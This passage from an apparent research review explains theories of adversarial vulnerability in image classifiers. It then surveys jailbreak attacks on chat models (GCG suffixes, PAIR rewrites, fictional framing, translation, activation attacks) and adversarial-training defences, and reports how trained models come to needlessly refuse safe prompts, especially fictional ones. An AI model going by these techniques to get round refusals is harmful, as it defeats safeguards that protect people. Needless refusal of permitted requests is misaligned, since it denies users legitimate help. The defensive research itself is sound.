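Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, repeated the comparison with photographs of seeds and food and with AI-generated pictures. They first estimated the volume of a box around each class as exp(−λn). The average λ was between 0.80 and 1.28 for images 32 pixels wide and between 2.27 and 2.91 for images 96 pixels wide, so classes become more localised as resolution rises. Even with λ = 0.80, the theorem for the cube would apply only to attacks that change pixel values by about half their range. The estimates are rough because the team needed heavily altered copies of the images to have enough data.

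The networks became easier to attack as image size increased, although localised classes could in principle be easier to defend. The team trained 192 networks on images between 64 and 400 pixels wide. From the smallest size to the largest, the mean squared change per pixel needed to fool the most robust network on 90% of images fell about sixfold for food and more than twentyfold for AI-generated pictures. The total ℓ2 length of the attack still rose, from about 2.0 to 5.2 for food, because the largest images have 39 times as many pixels as the smallest. It would have risen to about 12 if the change per pixel had stayed the same.

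Concentration of measure cannot explain this trend, because its assumptions fail for these images. Haldar and colleagues' theorem does predict that adding pixels without adding useful detail makes networks more vulnerable. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues do not determine whether the trend is caused by how geometry interacts with the data or by the design of the networks.

Adversarial examples can also arise from the geometry of a network's weights, with no assumption about the data. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (Daniely, 2025) fixes an input and applies concentration of measure to the random weights of an untrained network. For a fully connected network with 3,072 inputs and a suitable activation function, a change 18% as long as the input can flip the answer for at least 91% of random choices of weights. For convolutional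 networks, the guarantee depends on the number of channels at each position, and the three channels of a colour image are too few to give a useful bound.

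## Other explanations of adversarial vulnerability

Concentration of measure does not explain why ordinary networks have errors so close to natural images. Other explanations attribute this closeness to what networks learn and how they represent it.

### Linearity

Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear functions. As in the earlier four-input example, an FGSM step changes a linear classifier's score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. If the n weights have average absolute value m, the change is εmn, which grows with the number of pixels.

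An MNIST image has 784 pixels. If every weight is +0.1 or −0.1 and ε is 0.06, the attack changes the score by 0.06 × 0.1 × 784, or about 4.7. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel, and their total effect on the score has a standard deviation of 0.06 × 0.1 × √784, or about 0.17. The attack therefore has 28 times the effect of typical noise.

Whether a change of 4.7 is enough to flip the classification depends on how large the scores normally are. Suppose the classifier relies on a faint pattern that people don't notice. In class +1, each pixel is on average 0.03 brighter than mid-grey if its weight is positive and 0.03 darker if its weight is negative. Class −1 has the opposite pattern, and every pixel also has random noise with a standard deviation of 0.3. Scores then average 2.35 for class +1 and −2.35 for class −1, with a standard deviation of 0.84 within each class, so the classifier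 is wrong on only about 0.3% of inputs. The attack moves each pixel by only a fifth of the noise's standard deviation, but it reverses the sign of each class's average score and raises the error to 99.7%.

Deep networks are nonlinear overall, but they are usually built from nearly linear components, which are easier to train. To test whether this near-linearity matters for adversarial vulnerability, Goodfellow and colleagues tried a radial basis function (RBF) network, which gives confident answers only near particular learned points. It misclassified 55.4% of MNIST images perturbed with FGSM, but its average confidence in the wrong answers was 1.2%. A maxout network misclassified 89.4%, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its errors.

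The linear explanation also accounts for transfer, because models trained on the same task should learn similar weights. When a deep maxout network and a linear classifier both misclassified an adversarial example made for the maxout network, they chose the same wrong class 84.6% of the time. The corresponding figure for the maxout network and an RBF network was 54.3%.

Tanay and Griffin objected that a classifier's scores on ordinary images also grow with the number of pixels, so the attack's effect relative to those scores need not increase. They enlarged images of the digits 3 and 7 from 28 by 28 pixels to 200 by 200 and trained a linear classifier at each size. Both classifiers had an error rate of 2.7%, and an attack had to change the images by about 0.16 per pixel to make either one misclassify 99% of them. They also built a task with 10,000-pixel images in which the left half was noise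 and the right half was either all black or all white. The linear classifier learned to use the right half. To change its classification, an attacker had to turn that half past mid-grey, which made the image itself look like something between the two classes.

The objection is correct that higher dimension alone doesn't make a classifier more vulnerable. In the 784-pixel example, any ε above 0.03 reverses the average score, and adding more pixels with the same pattern would not change that threshold. But more pixels let a classifier be accurate using a fainter pattern. With 78,400 pixels, a pattern of 0.003 would give the same clean accuracy, and an ε just above 0.003 would reverse the average score. High dimension increases vulnerability when the data contain such faint patterns and the trained classifier relies on them. Linearity also can't fully explain the vulnerability of deep networks.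 PGD does much better than FGSM against them, but it would do no better if linearity were the whole explanation.

The linear explanation does not require misclassified inputs to have low probability density. In the 784-pixel example, the attack gives an input of class +1 exactly the pixel statistics of class −1, so the attacked input is as probable as a natural one. Goodfellow and colleagues also tested whether learning the data distribution would protect a model. They attacked a generative model of MNIST that could also classify digits. Its error rate was 0.88% on clean inputs and 97.5% under FGSM.

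For a linear classifier, they could write down exactly what adversarial training does. With label y = ±1 and bias b, the worst-case loss is

log(1 + exp(ε Σ|wᵢ| − y(w·x + b)))

Adversarial training of a linear classifier penalises the sum of the absolute values of its weights, but the penalty fades for inputs that the classifier gets right by a wide margin. Unlike a network with a hidden layer, a linear classifier cannot give a constant output around each training point and still give different outputs for different classes, so Goodfellow et al. expected adversarial training to help deep networks more.

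### Boundary tilting

Tanay and Griffin argued that adversarial examples exist when the decision boundary lies close to the data. If images vary very little in some direction, the boundary can tilt towards that direction, which brings it close to the data, and still classify nearly all natural images as before.

In their example, the data vary along two directions, with variances of 1 and 10⁻⁶. Tilting the boundary from 9 to 81 degrees changes the classification of only 0.2% of the data, but it reduces the distance to the boundary from 0.99 to 0.16 for an input one unit from the centre along the main direction. Tilting it to 89 degrees instead would reduce that distance to 0.017 and change the classification of only 1.8% of the data.

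They measured the strength of adversarial examples by the angle between the classifier's weight vector and the line joining the average images of the two classes. When the angle is near zero, an attack makes an image look more like the other class. When it is near 90 degrees, a tiny change that looks like noise is enough to change the classifier's prediction.

Overfitting can produce the tilt. Tanay and Griffin replaced 5% of the images in their black-and-white task with pure noise, which no classifier can label reliably. With a suitable penalty on large weights, the tilt was about 3 degrees. Without the penalty, the classifier fitted every training image, including the noise, and the tilt rose to 87 degrees, where the attack was barely visible. On the digits 3 and 7, weakening the penalty raised the tilt from about 4 to 83 degrees, while test error was lowest at an intermediate setting.

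Preprocessing can have an even larger effect. With the digit data rescaled to have equal variance in every direction, the classifier had a test error of 1.5%, but a change of length about 10⁻¹⁸ could alter its answer. The rescaling had greatly magnified directions that contained almost nothing except rounding error.

Boundary tilting is the rival explanation closest to the low-probability hypothesis. In the two-direction example, an attack that crosses the boundary at 81 degrees moves the input more than 150 standard deviations along the low-variance direction, so the resulting input is extremely improbable. Tilting is also consistent with networks' resistance to noise. Adversarial training should help because it adds training points that are displaced along the low-variance direction and that a tilted boundary misclassifies.

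There is good evidence that overfitting tilts the boundaries of linear classifiers, but Tanay and Griffin only conjectured that it does something similar in deep networks. If overfitting were the main cause of adversarial vulnerability, more training data should help considerably. In experiments by Stutz and colleagues, however, more training images barely changed the success rate of ordinary attacks. A boundary tilted by overfitting would also follow chance features of the training set, so changes that cross it should be uninformative about new images. A 2019 experiment found that such changes often contain a lot of information about new images.

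### Non-robust features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that networks are vulnerable because they use patterns that predict the class but that small changes can reverse. They defined a feature as any function f that turns an input into a number. With labels y = ±1, a feature is useful if the average of y·f(x) is positive. It is robust if the average stays positive even when an attacker makes the worst allowed change to each input. The faint pattern in the 784-pixel example is useful but not robust at ε = 0.06.

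Ordinary training rewards any useful feature, whether or not people can see it. To test whether networks rely on non-robust ones, Ilyas and colleagues created a training set that looks mislabelled:

1. Train an ordinary network on CIFAR-10.
2. For each training image, choose a target class.
3. Use PGD, with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, to make the network classify the image as the target.
4. Save the altered image with the target class as its label.
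5. Train a new network on these images in the ordinary way, then test it on unaltered images with their correct labels.

A picture that looked like a dog might therefore carry the label "cat". The team chose the target class at random in one version and gave each original class a fixed target in the other, so all dogs might be labelled "cat". They repeated the experiment on nine groups of animals from ImageNet.

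| Training set | Accuracy on normal CIFAR-10 test images | Accuracy on normal ImageNet test images |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, fixed targets | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The fixed targets are the harder test. If the network had learned from what people see in the images, it would have called every dog a cat and got almost every test image wrong. Instead, it classified 43.7% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly, over four times the 10% expected by chance. The perturbations must therefore contain information that helps to classify natural images.

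A complementary experiment used training images rebuilt to keep only the features used by an adversarially trained network. Ordinary training on these images gave 85.4% clean accuracy and 21.9% accuracy under PGD at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5. Under the same attack, ordinary training on the original images gave 0% accuracy, and adversarial training gave 70.9%. Changing the data alone therefore provided some robustness, but far less than adversarial training.

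Non-robust features could also explain why adversarial examples transfer between networks, since separately trained networks can learn the same features. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the fixed-target images. Adversarial examples tended to transfer most often to the designs that learned most from these images.

### Replies to the relabelling experiment

Several researchers questioned what the new networks had learned. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, showed that some visible features of the target class can leak into the random-target images. These robust features could account for at least 23.5 percentage points of the 88% accuracy. This leakage matters less for the fixed-target version, where the visible features point to the wrong class.

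Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, trained a network on unaltered but completely mislabelled images, and it also generalised to normal test images. Wallace describes the relabelling experiment as a special case of learning from errors. A trained network's mistakes partly reflect what it has learned, so another network may recover some of that knowledge from the wrong labels. Good test accuracy is therefore weaker evidence that the perturbations themselves contain useful patterns.

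Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, constructed adversarial examples that come from flaws in a particular classifier and not from the data distribution. These examples do not transfer to other networks, and training on them does not produce a good classifier. Ilyas and colleagues accept that such examples exist. They claim that useful non-robust features are enough to make a network vulnerable, even if other causes exist.

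Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) later challenged this explanation in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*. They tested whether the features help methods that first learn from images without labels, such as by filling in hidden patches or removing noise, and then apply a simple classifier to what the network has learned. For each of four learning methods, they divided the accuracy from robust or non-robust images by the accuracy from natural ones. On CIFAR-10, the lowest ratio was 0.79 for robust features and 0.31 for non-robust ones. Adversarial examples also transferred well between different network designs trained with labels, but poorly between learning methods.

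Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of learning. But a method that trains without labels is unlikely to learn a faint pattern when most of the image shows something else. Their results show that other methods mostly fail to learn the pattern, but it may still help predict labels. They also found that training on the rebuilt "robust" images gave limited protection against AutoAttack, with 12.4% accuracy in one ℓ∞ test at 4/255. This supports their view that changing the data is not enough to make a network robust.

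### What non-robust features predict

An attacked picture of a dog can combine the visible features of a dog with the faint features of a cat. Natural images may almost never have this combination, so the picture may well be improbable. But according to Ilyas and colleagues, the network fails because it learned the faint features from natural images of cats, not because it lacked training data near the attacked picture. If they are right, the picture can be improbable without its low probability causing the error.

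Their account also predicts that adversarial training will make a network discard useful information. It should therefore lower clean accuracy and require more data, as it does in practice. Ilyas and colleagues worked this out for two normally distributed classes with opposite means and the same variances. The best ordinary classifier divides the difference between the means in each direction by the variance there, so a direction with very little variance can get a large weight. For an ℓ2 budget that is not too large, adversarial training replaces a variance s with

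s/2 + 1/λ + √(s/λ + s²/4)

where λ gets smaller as the budget grows. If λ is 10, a variance of 1 becomes 1.19, which reduces the weight in that direction by 16%. A variance of 0.0001 becomes 0.103, which reduces the weight about a thousandfold. Adversarial training therefore mainly removes the classifier's reliance on directions in which a small change looks large compared with the normal variation.

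### Superposition

Another explanation concerns how a network stores the features it has learned. Interpretability researchers often treat each feature as a direction in the space of a layer's outputs. A layer with n units has only n directions at right angles to one another. But if most features are absent from most inputs, the layer can use superposition, representing many more than n features with directions that are almost at right angles.

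The overlap means that one active feature also slightly activates others. Networks can suppress this interference by ignoring weak activations, but an attacker can make it add up. Suppose a feature overlaps by 0.1 with each of 50 others, and the network ignores activations below 0.3. A natural input that fully activates two of the others produces interference of 0.2, which has no effect. An attacker who activates all 50 by 0.1 produces interference of 0.5, which is above the threshold.

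Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested this idea in small networks that compress 100 features into 20 hidden units and then reconstruct them. They varied the amount of superposition indirectly, by training 30 networks on data in which each feature was present between 10% and 100% of the time. The rarer the features were, the more of them the network packed into each hidden dimension. They measured how much an attack one-tenth the length of the average input could increase the reconstruction error. Vulnerability generally rose with superposition, apart from a dip when networks stored features as pairs pointing in opposite directions.

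They also tested the reverse effect and found that adversarial training reduced the number of features per dimension when the data stayed the same. The ordinary networks they examined had about twice as much interference as the robust ones.

This is causal evidence, but only for small networks that reconstruct their inputs. Making features rarer also changes the data, so it does not perfectly isolate the effect of superposition. Gorton and Lewis argue that the change in the data should make networks look less vulnerable, which would hide part of the effect. Adversarial training avoids this problem because the data stay the same. However, it changes other things about the network, and reduced superposition could be a by-product of robustness rather than its cause.

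Nobody knows how to measure superposition directly in a real image classifier. Gorton and Lewis studied 18-layer ResNets trained on ImageNet using a sparse autoencoder, a second network that tries to reconstruct a layer's outputs from a small number of features. Its reconstruction error was lower for networks trained against larger attacks. They take this as a sign of less superposition and say they know of no other likely explanation. Non-robust features could be another explanation, because a network that has discarded many faint features has fewer left to represent. That would also reduce superposition, but the network might be robust because it lost those features rather than because the remaining ones interfere less.

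PGD images activated an average of 351 autoencoder features in the last stage, compared with 126 for clean images. This is consistent with an attack that exploits many overlapping features at once. However, FGSM images activated only 128, so one-step attacks do not necessarily have this effect.

Superposition can't be necessary for adversarial examples, because FGSM fooled the linear classifier for the digits 3 and 7 on 99% of images, and that classifier has no hidden layer in which features could interfere. Superposition may still make deep networks more vulnerable. In that case, attacked inputs would produce combinations of features that natural inputs almost never produce, much as in the low-probability hypothesis. Adversarial training would help by penalizing harmful overlaps between features, but the network could then represent fewer features. This could explain why robust networks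 need to be larger.

### Class regions of very high dimension

In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) studied the class region, which they define as all possible images to which a network gives a class a probability above 0.9, including images that look like nothing to people. To sample it, they start with random pixels and follow the gradient until the probability passes 0.9.

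They measure the dimension of the samples with the participation ratio,

(Σ λⱼ)² / Σ λⱼ²

where λⱼ is the variance along the j-th principal direction. If the samples vary equally in k directions and not at all in the others, the ratio is k. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network with 94.8% clean accuracy, it was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072 for each class. Natural images of a class had a ratio of about 10. A second method, based on distances between neighbouring samples, gave at least 500 for the network and about 20 for natural images.

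A region can fill much of the input space and still contain almost no natural images, because nearly all possible 32-by-32 images look like noise. The "cat" region could therefore contain a tenth of all possible images and surround the natural pictures of dogs, yet include few of them.

Goodfellow and colleagues had seen an early sign of this. They gave an MNIST network random noise, and it assigned some digit a probability above 50% in 98% of cases. They could train a network to avoid this error completely without hurting its accuracy on digits, but changing the noise by one gradient step fooled it again.

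### Correlation and cause in the dimension of class regions

Salvatore and colleagues argue that a region of such high dimension must be close to almost every image, so an attacker never has far to go. They show a causal effect of dimension in a simplified model, where the class region is a d-dimensional ellipsoid placed at random in D dimensions. The expected squared distance to it from a random point is approximately

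(D − d)/6 + (max{0, √(d/6) − R})²

where R is a typical radius of the ellipsoid. With D = 3,072, the first term is 509 when d is 20 and only 2 when d is 3,060. In their simulation, the total fell from about 500 for low-dimensional ellipsoids to about 50 for full-dimensional ones. But a squared distance of 50 is still a distance of about 7, four times the longest change that a budget of 8/255 allows. The model shows that dimension can bring a region closer, but it doesn't explain why real attacks can be so small.

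For real networks, the evidence is a correlation. Among 18 CIFAR-10 networks, the more robust ones had class regions that were lower-dimensional and further from random images. The most robust network had a participation ratio of about 250, still far above that of natural images. Some samples from the more robust networks' lowest-dimensional classes were recognisable as horses, dogs or deer, while samples from ordinary networks looked like noise. But the correlation is loose. One network with 43% robust accuracy had ratios between 1,397 and 3,016, so some of its class regions had hardly changed by this measure even though it had become much more robust.

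Part of the correlation may come from how the researchers took the samples. Random pixels already have a participation ratio close to 3,072. If a class region is nearby, the search barely changes the starting noise and the samples keep that high ratio. If the region is far away, the search makes larger changes, which can add structure and lower the ratio. The measured dimension would then partly reflect distance, which is closely related to robustness. The ratio also does not measure size, since even a tiny ball in 3,072 dimensions has a ratio of 3,072.

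A test with CLIP, a network that matches images to text, supports this concern. The region for a string of random letters had about the same dimension as the region for "a photo of a bedroom", so the measurement seems to depend little on the concept. To show that dimension causes vulnerability in real networks, researchers would need to reduce the dimension by some method other than adversarial training and then measure robust accuracy. None of the 18 networks was trained specifically to have class regions of lower dimension.

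This account agrees with the low-probability hypothesis that most of the images a network gets wrong are improbable, but it contradicts the idea that they occupy little volume. It also predicts that adversarial training will make class regions smaller or simpler, as the correlation suggests. It does not explain why training produces such large regions. One likely reason is that ordinary training uses only natural images and so does little to restrict the network's answers on other images.

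### Which explanations are compatible

Most of these explanations are compatible because they describe different parts of the process. A network may learn faint but useful patterns, store them in overlapping directions, and add up their effects almost linearly. Small changes to many pixels could then change its answer, and each class region would come close to images of the other classes.

The explanation based on non-robust features conflicts most clearly with boundary tilting caused by overfitting. It requires the perturbation to contain information that helps to classify new images, but if overfitting is responsible, the perturbation should contain none. Both can occur in the same network. Tanay and Griffin separate adversarial examples that come with better accuracy from those caused only by overfitting. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) makes a similar distinction between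 examples that use non-robust features and "adversarial bugs", which are blind spots of a particular set of weights. The relabelling experiment suggests that examples that use non-robust features are common, and Nakkiran's construction proves that adversarial bugs exist.

The low-probability hypothesis is compatible with all of these accounts as a description of where many adversarial examples lie. As an explanation of why networks fail on those examples, it fits boundary tilting and superposition best, because the harmful directions or combinations of features in those accounts are rare in natural data. It conflicts with the non-robust features account, in which a network learns such features from ordinary images and would still rely on them no matter how many more ordinary images it was trained on.

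## Both questions in language models

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to comply anyway, and most adversarial training of chat models aims to prevent jailbreaks.

### What changes with text

Unlike a pixel value, a token can't change by a tiny amount. An attacker has to replace whole tokens, so the gradient is only a rough guide to which replacements might work. The best-known white-box attack, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), uses gradients to find promising replacements and then tests them on the model. The result is usually a nonsense string at the end of the prompt.

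Text also has no small norm ball in which every prompt keeps its meaning. Adding the word "not" changes one token and can reverse a request, while a translation changes every token and preserves it. Researchers therefore define the attacker's options by intent. Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and Bojchevski (2026), in *Adversarial Self-Distillation*, give the goal of training as, in effect,

min over θ of E [ max over x′ in A(x) of P(the model complies with x, given x′) ]

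Here x is a harmful request, and A(x) contains every prompt with the same harmful intent that the attacker can build from it. Nobody can list all of A(x), so each training method searches only part of it.

An open-ended answer has no fixed label to check, so a second language model usually judges whether the answer is harmful. These judges make mistakes. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) estimated that in some cases most of the attacks their judge counted as successful may have failed.

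No attack can jailbreak a model that refuses everything, so attack success rates mean little without a measure of needless refusals. The usual test is XSTest, a set of 250 safe prompts that look unsafe, such as questions about how to "kill" a computer process.

### An early test with human attackers

Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) worked on a simpler task in *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability*. One model continued short stories, and a classifier had to reject any continuation in which a character was injured. The attackers could use any wording.

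The team ran three rounds of attacks and, after each round, retrained the classifier on all the data collected so far. In the first round, contractors wrote descriptions of injuries that the classifier missed. In the second, a language model paraphrased those examples. In the third, the contractors used a tool that suggested word changes likely to fool the classifier.

Finding a new failure with the tool took 13 minutes on average before adversarial training and 26 minutes after all three rounds. Without the tool, the average rose from 20 minutes to 44. The time with the tool had already risen for classifiers trained only on the earlier rounds, so some robustness carried over to a held-out attack.

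This improvement did not appear on an ordinary test set, where the first and last classifiers each missed two of 2,447 injuries. Both rejected about a quarter of the harmless snippets because the team had chosen a very cautious threshold.

Most of the final classifier's remaining failures were not new, as the examples that fooled it worked nearly as well on the earlier classifiers. The researchers also found more blatant failures than the contractors did, partly by using different strategies, so the contractors' times probably overstate how well the classifier would resist a new kind of attacker.

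### Model size and training compute

Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, replaced the human attackers with automatic search. They mainly studied classification tasks, such as detecting spam, where the right answer is clear. Their training loop resembles the pool that Szegedy and colleagues used for images:

1. Attack the current model and add 200 attacked examples to a pool.
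2. Draw 1,000 examples from the pool and the clean training data.
3. Train the model on them and repeat.

The attack was GCG, which added ten tokens to the end of the text. On several tasks, five rounds of adversarial training lowered its success rate from above 90% to below 20%, and further rounds lowered it to below 5% for models of every size. The team then changed the attack. The table gives the results on the spam task for Pythia, a family of research models with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters.

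| Attack used in the test | Effect of training on GCG at the end of the text |
|---|---|
| BEAST, a weaker search that adds 25 tokens at the end | Robustness carried over at every size |
| GCG, with the tokens 90% of the way through the text | Large models kept most of their robustness, while small ones improved slowly or levelled off |
| GCG, with the tokens at the start | No model became reliably robust |

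The last attack uses the same algorithm and the same number of tokens as the training attack, so its position alone was enough to defeat the training. The team ran this test only once for each model size because it required so much computation. Training on a weak attack also transferred poorly. Training on random tokens reduced GCG's success rate against small models from above 95% to below 75%, and larger models gained less.

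Larger models needed fewer rounds to reach a given level of robustness but more computation. At every size, the attack succeeded more often if both sides doubled their computation, so the attacker had the advantage. This advantage was greater for attacks that differed from the one used in training. The advantage shrank as models grew, so Howe and colleagues suggest that defenders could eventually gain it. Their suggestion extrapolates well beyond the models they tested, which are small by current standards.

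Model size gives less protection without adversarial training. Howe and colleagues found no consistent benefit from size across tasks, and *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) found that size did not predict robustness among seven chat models with 3 to 14 billion parameters.

Robustness transfers more easily to longer attacks of the same kind. According to *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks* (2025), a model can withstand added strings of length M after training on strings whose length is proportional to √M. Defending against strings four times as long therefore requires training strings only about twice as long.

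### Attacks on embeddings and activations

Searching for text attacks during training takes a lot of computation. Xhonneux and Günnemann (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, instead attack the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside the model. Embeddings can change by small amounts, so gradient methods work on them much as they do on pixels. The altered embeddings generally match no real token, so no user could type them, yet training on them also made models more robust to text attacks. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) offers a partial explanation. It proves, for a simplified linear model, that a bound on the error under text attacks shrinks as the training perturbations get larger.

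Sheshadri and colleagues applied the same idea to activations, the values that the model computes in its later layers. If f turns a prompt x into activations and g turns activations into an answer, the attacker solves

minimise L(g(f(x) + δ), harmful answer) subject to ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ε

Training then proceeds as follows:

1. Take a harmful request, a harmful answer to it and a refusal.
2. Use PGD to find changes to the activations at four layers that make the harmful answer likely.
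3. With those changes in place, update the model to make the refusal more likely and the harmful answer less likely.
4. Train on ordinary conversations as well, so that the model remains useful.

The table shows attack success rates for Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta. The last column shows results after training that combined attacks on embeddings and activations. This training used no text attacks, so every attack in the table uses a search method that was held out from it.

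| Test attack | Original model | Refusal training | With internal attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | 8.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| PAIR, in which another model rewrites the request | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| Starting the answer for the model | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| AutoPrompt, a gradient-guided search | 15.1% | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| GCG | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| Many examples of compliance, plus GCG | 16.5% | 3.3% | 0.0% |

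The new model still answered 99.8% of benign requests. The training took nine times as much computation as refusal training alone. R2D2, a method from *HarmBench* (2024) that trains on GCG strings, took over 700 times as much as the version with internal attacks.

Later tests were much less favourable. When Akhondzadeh and colleagues attacked the released model in 2026, PAIR succeeded on 56% of harmful requests, and at least one of their attacks succeeded on 96%. The model answered only 53% of the safe XSTest prompts, compared with 80% for the original model. The two teams used different requests and attack settings, but the gap is too large for the 2024 figures to serve as a general measure of robustness.

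### Attack families left out of training

*Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) notes that researchers rarely test whether adversarial training of language models transfers to other attacks. Markasserithodi, Joshi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *CHASE*. They used reinforcement learning to train an attacker that rewrites harmful requests, without showing it any known jailbreaks. They multiplied a score for getting past the model's refusals by a score for keeping the original intent, so a rewrite that failed at either got almost no reward. They then trained Llama 3.1 8B to refuse the successful rewrites.

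The test used five attack families that this training had left out. The researchers scored each answer for harm from 0 to 1, with 0 for any refusal. The average score fell 43.2%, from 0.479 to 0.272. When they repeated the training with prompts from PAIR alone, the average fell only 28.6%, even though PAIR was one of the five test families. More varied training attacks therefore seem to help, at least for this model.

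The average covers large differences between attacks. On one set of requests, the harm score fell from 0.509 to 0.128 under AutoDAN, which evolves prompts by a genetic search. It fell only from 0.705 to 0.565 under PAIR, probably because PAIR revises its prompt after each refusal. It rose from 0.040 to 0.115 under translation into less common languages.

How often the trained model refuses safe prompts depends on the prompts. It answered all 100 ordinary requests in one test but only 44.4% of the XSTest prompts. It answered 96% of the XSTest prompts about public figures and 8% of those set in games or fiction. Many jailbreaks use fictional settings, and the model had apparently learned to treat such settings as a sign of an attack. Its score for conversation quality also fell from 7.42 to 5.50 out of 10.

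*Antares-Smaug* (2026) gives more direct evidence of what transfers. The researchers trained models on one attack family at a time. In two of the families, the attacker adds text that names an option for the model to choose. Training on one of these lowered its own success rate by 22.1 percentage points and that of held-out attacks using similar sentences by 30.0 points. But it lowered the success rate of attacks using unusual Unicode characters by only 2.2 points, and that of attacks hidden in the descriptions of options by 0.5 points. The models had learned to resist a kind of sentence, much as image networks resist new attacks mainly when those attacks exploit features the networks have learned to ignore.

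Some defences may work without training on attacks. *AttentionSwitch* (2026) adjusts selected attention heads, the parts of a model that pass information between tokens. A model trained only on plain harmful requests rejected 96.4% of attacks, compared with 96.6% when training also included two families of jailbreaks. Both versions wrongly refused about 10% of safe requests. The form of the attack may matter less if the model can recognise the harmful request inside an unfamiliar prompt.

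### Training prompts from a learned distribution

Choosing attack families by hand will always leave gaps. Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, argue that adversarial training has concentrated on finding the worst change to each training prompt and neglected how few prompts it starts from. A model may resist an optimised attack but comply when a user puts the same request in the past tense. Their method, distributional adversarial training, draws new prompts from a diffusion language model, which can fill in missing text anywhere in a passage:

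1. Fix the opening of a harmful answer and have the diffusion model generate 1,000 prompts that could have led to it.
2. Keep the 16 prompts that draw the most harmful answers from the model under training.
3. Attack the embeddings of these prompts and train the model to refuse.

With 100 harmful behaviours, this gives 1,600 prompts. The approach resembles using generated images to fill gaps in CIFAR-10, but the generator here was trained on far more data than the small set of harmful requests.

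Hu and colleagues also proved that the model's average worst-case loss differs by at most 2Mε between the true distribution of prompts and the generated one, where M is the largest possible loss and ε is the average distance between the two distributions, on a scale from 0 to 1. With M = 1 and ε = 0.05, the difference is at most 0.1. The bound covers an average over prompts, so it does not protect against an attacker who picks a prompt that both distributions almost never produce.

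On Llama 3 8B, at least one of five attacks succeeded on 36% of test requests. This rate was 88% after training on embedding attacks alone and 77% for a version of *MixAT* (2025), which combines text and embedding attacks. MixAT had resisted two other attacks left out of its training, so a model that resists a few held-out attacks may still be vulnerable to others.

Most of the improvement was against inpainting, an attack that uses the same diffusion model that generated the training prompts. Inpainting succeeded on 32% of requests, compared with 88% after embedding training alone. The two methods gave about equal robustness to the other four attacks. The test requests were new, but inpainting, the strongest attack, was not held out.

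Akhondzadeh and colleagues repeated the evaluation in October 2026 and found the method much weaker, mainly because their version of PAIR succeeded far more often. They also proposed adversarial self-distillation, which uses two copies of the model. One copy writes an answer to the attacked request, while the other receives the original request, which it normally refuses. At each token, training moves the first copy's predictions towards the second's, so the model learns to refuse even after it has begun to comply.

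| Model and training | At least one attack succeeds | PAIR succeeds | Safe XSTest prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 14B, original | 100% | 92% | 84% |
| Distributional training | 44% | 35% | 50% |
| Self-distillation | 14% | 3% | 31% |
| Llama 3 8B, original | 100% | 70% | 80% |
| Distributional training | 47% | 38% | 42% |
| Self-distillation | 8% | 0% | 44% |

Hu and colleagues had reported 18% for Qwen, an open model from Alibaba, but the figure in the new test was 44%. The low figures for self-distillation are not evidence that it transfers to unseen attacks either, because its training used the same types of attack as the test.

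For Qwen, each gain in robustness came with more needless refusals. The self-distilled model refused 64% of safe prompts that used figurative language, while the original refused 4%. Also training on ordinary conversations reduces these refusals. After one round of self-distillation, Llama 3 answered 76% of safe prompts with this extra training and none without it.

Distributional training also narrowed Qwen's responses to plain harmful requests so much that 99.66% of 100,000 replies were identical. When given the first eight tokens of a compliant answer, the model no longer refused directly and mostly produced broken text. Self-distillation preserved more refusals in this test, but the share fell as the supplied opening got longer.

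### Perplexity filters

The low-probability hypothesis has a natural test in text, because language models already estimate how probable a text is. The usual measure is perplexity. For n tokens it is

exp( −(1/n) Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) )

A perplexity of 20 means each token is about as hard for the model to predict as a choice among 20 equally likely ones. Suppose a request has 20 tokens, each with a probability of 1/20, and an attacker adds ten nonsense tokens, each with a probability of 1/10,000. The perplexity rises from 20 to about 159. If the request has 200 tokens, the same attack raises it only to about 27. A windowed filter avoids this dilution by measuring short stretches of text separately, and a ten-token window over the nonsense would have a perplexity of 10,000.

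In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023), both kinds of filter caught every GCG prompt and let through every unaltered harmful request. This result fits the hypothesis better than the likelihood tests on images did, where random noise also made images improbable but caused few errors. However, *Against The Achilles' Heel* (2024), a survey, cites a finding that relying on perplexity alone could flag many harmless prompts.

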